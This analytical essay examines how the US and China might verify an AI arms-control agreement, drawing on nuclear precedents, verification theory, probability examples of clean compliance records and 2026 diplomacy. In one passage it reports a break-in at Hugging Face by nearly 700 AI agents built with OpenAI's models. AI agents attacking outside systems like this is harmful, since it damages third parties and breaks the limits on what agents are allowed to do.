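American politicians demanded on-site inspections more often than they considered being inspected themselves. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed might not like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works".

Iraq's government had a more immediate fear, that inspections would be used to spy on its leader's security. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the people who protected Saddam Hussein. This does not excuse Iraq's obstruction, because it had many weapons violations to hide, but even an Iraq with no banned weapons would have had a reason to keep inspectors out.

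The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem as a general explanation for why rivals seldom agree to limit arms in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off. But an agreement needs enough transparency to show that each side is complying, and that transparency can reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war. Arms control is possible only if each side can safely allow enough transparency to reassure the other.

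An example with invented numbers shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose a country's satellites give it a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and each sensitive site that its rival opens adds 10 percentage points. The country will sign only if the chance is at least 60 per cent, so the rival has to open three sites. The rival would save 10 billion dollars by avoiding an arms race, but each open site would expose secrets worth 4 billion. Opening three would expose secrets worth 12 billion, so the rival will open at most two. That would give a 50 per cent chance of detection, and the talks fail.

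Either of two changes would make the agreement workable. If better satellites raised the starting figure to 40 per cent, two open sites would be enough. If inspectors could learn what they needed while exposing half as many secrets, opening three sites would cost the rival 6 billion dollars, and both countries would gain from the deal.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The argument explains well why governments can sincerely want an agreement and still refuse the inspections it needs. It is harder to apply in advance, because a government that exaggerates its secrets to avoid inspection looks much like one that really has secrets to protect.

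Verifying an AI agreement could expose commercial secrets as well as military ones. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, which data centres serve its armed forces and how a leading company organises its research. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China worry that sharing safety data is a ruse to steal their technology. Americans have similar suspicions. Senator Richard Blumenthal warned in Semafor's *Debatable* that even talks with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

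### Standards as settlements within governments

Tolerance for undetected cheating also varies within governments. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher argues that officials and politicians disagree about how hostile the rival is and how useful an agreement would be, so the same uncertainty seems acceptable to some and alarming to others. She rejects both the idea that verification is a technical problem that better instruments will solve and the idea that objections to it are merely excuses. Supporters of a treaty have to choose a standard of verification that will win over enough doubters at home, and they also have to persuade the other country, whose government is divided too.

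On this account, a standard such as "adequate" or "effective" is a political settlement, and its vagueness is useful because people who disagree can all accept it. The US demand for seven inspections in 1963 fits this theory, although better earthquake data also helped lower the number. But a settlement that satisfies one country's doubters may be unacceptable to the other country, and the Soviet Union never agreed to seven inspections.

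In the United States, a treaty's supporters have to win over two-thirds of the Senate, which they failed to do in 1999. The Harris brothers interviewed leading arms control negotiators about the prospects for AI for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. In the interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect a serious AI accident before any agreement, and give the example of a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They expect Trump would then deal directly with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and think the United States should have tools ready to enforce whatever the two agreed.

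The negotiators' doubts about treaties deserve weight, but a president has other options. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A president can also make a political deal without a vote, but the next president can drop it just as easily. China might reasonably want more evidence of compliance, or more protection in case the deal collapsed, before relying on it.

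Senators have said little about AI talks, and their views have not followed party lines. In May 2026 the Republican James Lankford supported the talks. Among Democrats, Andy Kim was open to them but wanted more detail, and Blumenthal was very wary. They were discussing a dialogue, though, and might feel differently about a treaty that restricted American companies.

China's leaders do not need an elected senate's consent, but the agencies the Asia Society lists include the security services and the armed forces, which may have very different views about letting foreigners into data centres. Outsiders can see much less of any such disagreement than of a Senate debate.

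Like the Harrises, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks agreement may have to wait for a disaster, telling The Economist that progress "might also need some accident or crisis". The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Soviet–American hotline came nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China has never been through anything similar. Even after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, so they banned only the tests they could monitor from abroad. After an AI disaster, leaders might likewise agree to limit only what was easiest to monitor, even if something else had caused the disaster.

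### Secrecy, doubt and rising demands

In an August 2026 War on the Rocks essay on AI limits, Mark Daley says he thinks these causes will make one another worse. When a government restricts inspectors' access to protect its secrets, the other side has doubts, which politicians who dislike the agreement use to demand more access. Those demands put more secrets at risk, so the first government has a stronger reason to restrict access.

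Better monitoring technology may not break this cycle. Daley agrees with optimists that satellites, sensors and automated analysis let governments check more while intruding less, but argues that AI can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A series of reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them with the AI of five years later, so a government might refuse in 2027 to share data that no analyst could exploit until 2032.

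Daley proposes that monitoring should keep evidence of compliance separate from all other information, and let the inspected country check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would reduce the security a country loses by opening each site. Daley admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a determined state.

His argument about the direction of the pressure is persuasive, but governments have stopped such a cycle before. In 1987 the United States retreated from its more intrusive INF demands, partly because Soviet inspectors would have received the same rights on American territory. A government that wants an agreement has good reason to limit its demands when it must grant the same access in return. This does not restrain politicians who want the talks to fail, because they can demand any amount of access without expecting to grant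 it.

Ankit Panda, an expert on nuclear weapons, writes in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that one lesson of nuclear verification is to avoid worst-case thinking. Daley's cycle depends on that kind of thinking, since any gap in the evidence looks intolerable to someone who assumes that the rival is hiding the worst thing the gap could conceal.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

By late 2026, neither government had publicly stated how much undetected cheating it would accept in an AI agreement. Their officials had mostly discussed whether to hold talks and what the talks should cover.

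American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said the Chinese side was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage and did not take the risks seriously. According to *MAD problem*, people familiar with the talks said China would not discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its export controls on chips. Center thinks that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak about them a little more openly.

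In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Trump and Xi met later that month. In its account of the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. China, in its own account, said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement.

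The situation slightly resembles that of 1946, with Americans asking for information and their rivals asking for agreement on a principle. But Baruch offered to give up American weapons eventually, while the Trump administration has not offered to limit American AI. Some Americans think it should. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would restrict China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on America's. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports the talks but opposes any enforceable limits, because other countries could use them to catch up.

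Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". According to The Korea Times, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. In September, China's foreign ministry replied to calls for a slowdown by criticising threat narratives and "vicious competition". It did not comment on any particular way to slow development.

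Chinese scholars have been more specific. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names verification and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles to cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging methods for testing models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that Washington designed alone. She objects to Washington setting the rules alone, so better instruments would not answer her objection, but jointly designed tests might. American and Chinese researchers published a joint paper on verification in November 2026.

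IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") argues, more hopefully, that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. The United States and Russia never opened their whole nuclear arsenals under New START, and countries could likewise submit only their riskiest AI models for testing. Governments can accept partial inspection, but technology can make them more willing by limiting what inspectors learn about their secrets. Letting a country choose which models to submit would also do nothing to reveal a covert project.

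### Countries outside the two leaders

Other countries would have to decide how much uncertainty they could accept, often with much weaker intelligence. They faced this problem in the Cold War, when only the two superpowers had extensive satellite monitoring. In 1978 France proposed an international satellite agency that would give everyone independent evidence. Neither superpower supported the proposal, and the agency was never created. Countries without their own satellites had to rely on what others chose to tell them.

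An AI agreement would need the help of some of these countries. Daley notes that others host relevant chips and cloud services, and could provide computing for a training run spread across several places. The Netherlands and Taiwan also control important parts of the chip supply chain. Such countries could refuse to supply a cheater or let inspectors use their sales records, but they might not share Washington's or Beijing's view of how much evidence is enough. A country that earned money from renting out chips might want strong proof before cutting off a large customer.

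Chinese scholars say they want AI governance to include more countries. Sun rejects a two-country "G2" running AI and would start by asking Britain, France and Russia to join the American and Chinese commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Cai says AI governance must not be a closed club and must include the Global South. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A larger membership could make an agreement look fairer, but in Wan and colleagues' comparison of past treaties, those with many members usually had weaker verification.

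In The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, said the proposed incident channel was easily achievable but doubted that the two governments would use it effectively. He also noted that it left out private companies. This omission matters for smaller countries, because an American or Chinese company may run the data centres on their territory. Their governments would need to know what the company was doing before they could assure anyone else about it.

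## Can verification build confidence step by step, without proving compliance?

The arrangements that Washington and Beijing made in 2026 set no limits on AI, so they cannot show that either side is complying with any. Their supporters have the more modest hope that small steps will give each government enough confidence in the other to try larger ones.

One hope is that verification will provide evidence over time that makes cheating seem more or less likely. Inspectors would then only have to give a government enough reason to continue for another year, rather than prove compliance in the first. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and argues that such checks kept a treaty going without trust. The X-rays could also have gradually given Americans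 some reason for trust, at least about what left that factory.

### Five clean years

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is running a covert project, and its monitoring has a 30 per cent chance each year of finding one. The odds of cheating start at 1 to 4. A project would escape notice for a year 70 per cent of the time, so each year without a discovery multiplies those odds by 0.7. The government's suspicion should fall to about 15 per cent after one clean year, 11 per cent after two and 4 per cent after five. (This assumes no false alarms, but a few would make little difference.)

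A more suspicious government, starting at 60 per cent, should be down to 20 per cent after five clean years and 4 per cent after ten. The same evidence brings the two governments' estimates closer together, but the second needs five more years to become as confident as the first. Two senators who started that far apart could reasonably disagree for most of a decade.

The calculation also depends on the 30 per cent detection chance being right. If the monitoring's chance of finding a project each year were actually 5 per cent, five clean years should lower suspicion only from 20 per cent to 16 per cent.

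Even when the 30 per cent is right for the first year, a clean record can mean much less than it seems to. The table shows how suspicion falls from 20 per cent under four different assumptions:

| Assumption | After one clean year | After five | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year is an independent chance | 15% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Half of covert projects are easy to find (50% a year) and half are hard (10%) | 15% | 7% | 4% |
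| Half are in a blind spot, and monitors find the others 60% of the time each year | 15% | 11% | 11% |
| After the first year, a party that has complied so far has a 5% chance each year of starting to cheat | 15% | 13% | 12% |

In the second row, the years are not independent, so each further clean year is weaker evidence than the last. In the third row, half the possible projects are somewhere the monitors never look, such as a data centre disguised as a factory in a country that hasn't signed the agreement, so suspicion can't fall below 11 per cent however long the agreement lasts. If every cheater knew about the blind spot and used it, suspicion should stay at 20 per cent.

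The fourth row shows the difference between past and future compliance. A clean record is evidence about what a government has done, but its leaders may change, or the temptation to cheat may grow. The temptation is especially likely to grow with AI, because a project that starts in the sixth year of an agreement can use five years of improvements in algorithms.

A government might also plan from the start to comply for five years and then cheat. Its record over those years would look the same as an honest government's, so it would be no evidence against such a plan. Inspecting less after a clean record, as the IAEA does in some countries, saves money when the state is honest but makes cheating easier for a state that has been waiting to do it.

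All four rows begin with the same 15 per cent, so one successful year cannot tell a government which row it is in.

### Steps a cheater would not want to take

Inspections cannot expose a state that plans to cheat until it starts cheating, but its behaviour before then may offer evidence of its intentions. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Other states cannot see this preference directly, but a trustworthy state can send what he calls a costly signal by taking a step that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to take.

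Complying with a step is a poor signal of trustworthiness if a cheater gives up almost nothing by doing so. Suppose that cheating on a small first agreement would gain an untrustworthy state 1 and certainly get it caught, while cheating on a larger agreement later would gain it 10. If complying now gives it a 20 per cent chance of reaching the larger agreement, waiting has an expected gain of 2, so it complies. An honest state would comply too, so compliance doesn't distinguish between them. If cheating on the first agreement would gain 4 instead, the untrustworthy state would cheat at once and reveal itself.

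In practice, usually only some cheaters will refuse to take a step. If one untrustworthy state in four would take it, and every trustworthy one would, then seeing a state take it should lower the suspicion that the state is untrustworthy from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. Four clean years lower it by roughly as much in the first row of the table. But a step large enough to tempt a cheater also exposes an honest state to a larger loss if the other side betrays it, so the first steps have to be small enough for an honest state to survive a betrayal.

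Kydd explains the end of the Cold War partly in this way. Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, and in December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops. A leader who planned to attack or intimidate Western Europe would have been unlikely to do this. The Soviet economy was failing, so the cuts may have been a smaller sacrifice than they seemed, but they still removed military options that an aggressive government would have wanted to keep.

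Kydd's theory suggests caution about which AI measures count as signals. Opening a data centre to foreign inspectors is a large sacrifice, but much of it is the loss of commercial secrets, which an honest country and a cheater would both suffer. Letting a rival trace every purchase of AI chips would be more informative, because an honest country would lose some privacy while a cheater might lose its whole project.

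### Two decades of seismic trials

A record of no detected violations means little unless governments know how good the monitoring is. They can start to find out before they agree on any limits. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban.

In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their seismic data. Under its mandate, the group could not judge whether such a network would be adequate to verify a test ban. This restriction allowed American, Soviet and other scientists to keep working together for years while their governments disagreed about whether to have a ban.

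In the group's first large trial, in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements of each tremor. Participants in a second trial, in 1991, exchanged full recordings and used four data centres. The experts concluded that a single centre would work better, and their third trial, which began in January 1995, used a prototype centre near Washington. When diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, they could base its seismic network on equipment and procedures that scientists had already tried.

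The trials showed how well the stations could detect and locate tremors and whether governments would supply data on time, but they were not meant to show whether any country would keep a ban. Several countries were still testing openly for much of this time, so seismologists could check their methods on real explosions. But those countries had little reason to muffle legal tests, so the trials were a better guide to detecting ordinary explosions than hidden ones. The US Senate still had doubts about verification in 1999, after more than twenty years of this work.

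The United States and the Soviet Union also tested verification in August and September 1988, when each let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its test sites and measure a nuclear explosion. They wanted to settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate approved that treaty in 1990, after the two governments agreed on new verification rules. The experiment gave both sides better measurements and showed that each was willing to admit the other's experts to a very secret place.

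### The dialogue and the incident channel

The American and Chinese arrangements of 2026 are further from verification than either of these precedents. War on the Rocks (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped giving other European states the information about its armed forces that it had promised them.

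Trump and Xi agreed in September to create a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

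Some Chinese commentators wanted firmer rules too. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?") proposed agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which incidents governments must report and how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It added that without reports nobody can build a record of cases to learn from.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for such a rule was an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. There had been recent examples, including the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling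 each other about them.

A working channel could provide some evidence of candour. A government shows little candour by reporting a break-in its rival has already discovered, but a secretive government would probably not report an embarrassing accident that nobody else knew about. Silence is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing has happened or that the government is hiding an incident. And no government would use the channel to report its own covert project, so even a perfect record of reporting accidents would be weak evidence that no such project existed.

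Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump then announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

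The most specific result was an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, since a missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer chose its target. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds might also satisfy the wording.

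Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins") reported that officials would hold the next round of the dialogue on 27 November. By early December, no result had been widely reported. Exchanging test methods would help each side understand what the other means by a dangerous model, but it would not reveal which models the other had built.

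By Kydd's standard, none of this is much of a signal, because a government planning to cheat could agree to all of it without giving up much. Trump had said in September that he did not want to go further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Joint papers, expert exchanges and test data centres

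Researchers have gone further than their governments. In their joint American and Chinese paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, one relies on people who oversee a developer's work, another on mathematical proofs about a computation, and the third on chips and data centres. They acknowledge that these methods vary in maturity and still need testing, as well as discussion with public authorities and companies.

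It shows that experts from both countries can agree on what to investigate, which is useful because Chinese scholars have objected to rules that the US government designs alone. But it commits neither government to anything. The Group of Scientific Experts had more weight because governments appointed its members and ran the stations that took part in its trials.

Panda and James McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" in their September essay. They want people who work on AI verification to talk more with those experienced in nuclear verification, and they recommend preparing the technical work even when an agreement seems unlikely. Their reason is that good technical ideas still have to become diplomatic agreements and lasting institutions, and the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. Such exchanges could save AI researchers from repeating old mistakes, such as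 leaving a treaty's key terms vague, but would provide no evidence about whether China or the United States would comply.

Some of the methods already work on a small scale. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. Rivals could use the same idea to check a declared training run while protecting its secrets. But the three organisations were cooperating willingly, so the demonstration did not show how the method would perform against a government that supplied false data or kept some of its computers out of the exchange.

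A test data centre could come closer to those conditions. Engineers from both countries would install monitoring equipment in a building full of AI chips, and one team would try to run jobs without the other noticing. Each side could examine the equipment and try to break it before relying on it at home. This would be one way to do the mutually trusted research on verification that Shih and colleagues call for.

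If the monitors caught all ten secret jobs in a test, they could be 95 per cent confident only that their detection probability was above 74 per cent. They would have to catch 59 in a row to be equally confident that it was above 95 per cent. Even then, the figure would apply only to the tricks the testers had thought of, and a government might keep its best trick for later. The test also could not measure the chance of finding an undeclared data centre. To measure that, one country could set up a few ordinary-looking buildings with AI chips inside and see whether the other's analysts could find them, although perhaps neither would want to reveal how well its intelligence agencies had done.

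### The danger of false comfort

All these measures may reassure governments more than they should. A country could spend years exchanging test methods and reporting accidents, see nothing wrong, and then lose to a covert project that none of this would have revealed. Iraq's clean inspections before 1991 gave this kind of false comfort, and Colonel Smith feared in 1963 that a poorly inspected test ban would do the same.

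A government can guard against this by relying on each step only as far as the evidence allows. Suppose it will accept an expected harm of 2 units from undetected cheating. While it sees a 20 per cent chance of such cheating, it can sign an agreement under which the cheating would do it 10 units of harm. Once it sees only a 4 per cent chance, it can sign one where the harm would be 50 units.

This works well when the stakes can rise gradually, but badly if a single violation could be decisive. If a successful covert project would mean a loss of 1,000 for the government, its suspicion would have to fall to 0.2 per cent. That would take 14 clean years in the first row of the table, and would never happen with a blind spot as large as the one in the third row. A clean record alone cannot give a government with such stakes the confidence it wants, so it would need to shrink the blind spot, limit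 the damage a hidden project could do, or decide that the risk was still smaller than the risk of having no agreement.

The objection is weaker against the steps governments have taken so far, because those steps have not led anyone to relax much. Two days before the November summit began, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times. A channel for reporting accidents does little harm if both countries keep watching each other as closely as before. It becomes dangerous if politicians present it as a substitute for monitoring, or if officials ignore evidence of cheating to protect the dialogue.

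Tests of the monitoring equipment are also less likely to create false confidence than years without a detected violation, because the equipment can fail a test. If a test shows that the equipment misses half of all secret jobs, the government will become less confident, and it will know about the problem before it depends on the equipment.

Time is a more serious problem for a gradual approach. The seismologists had two decades, during which the basic physics of a nuclear explosion did not change. AI developers may need far less time to build systems that governments would want to limit. Monitors with a 30 per cent annual chance of finding a covert project would need to raise it to 83 per cent to provide five years' worth of reassurance in one year. Governments cannot build up a clean record until they have an agreement, but they could start testing the instruments now.
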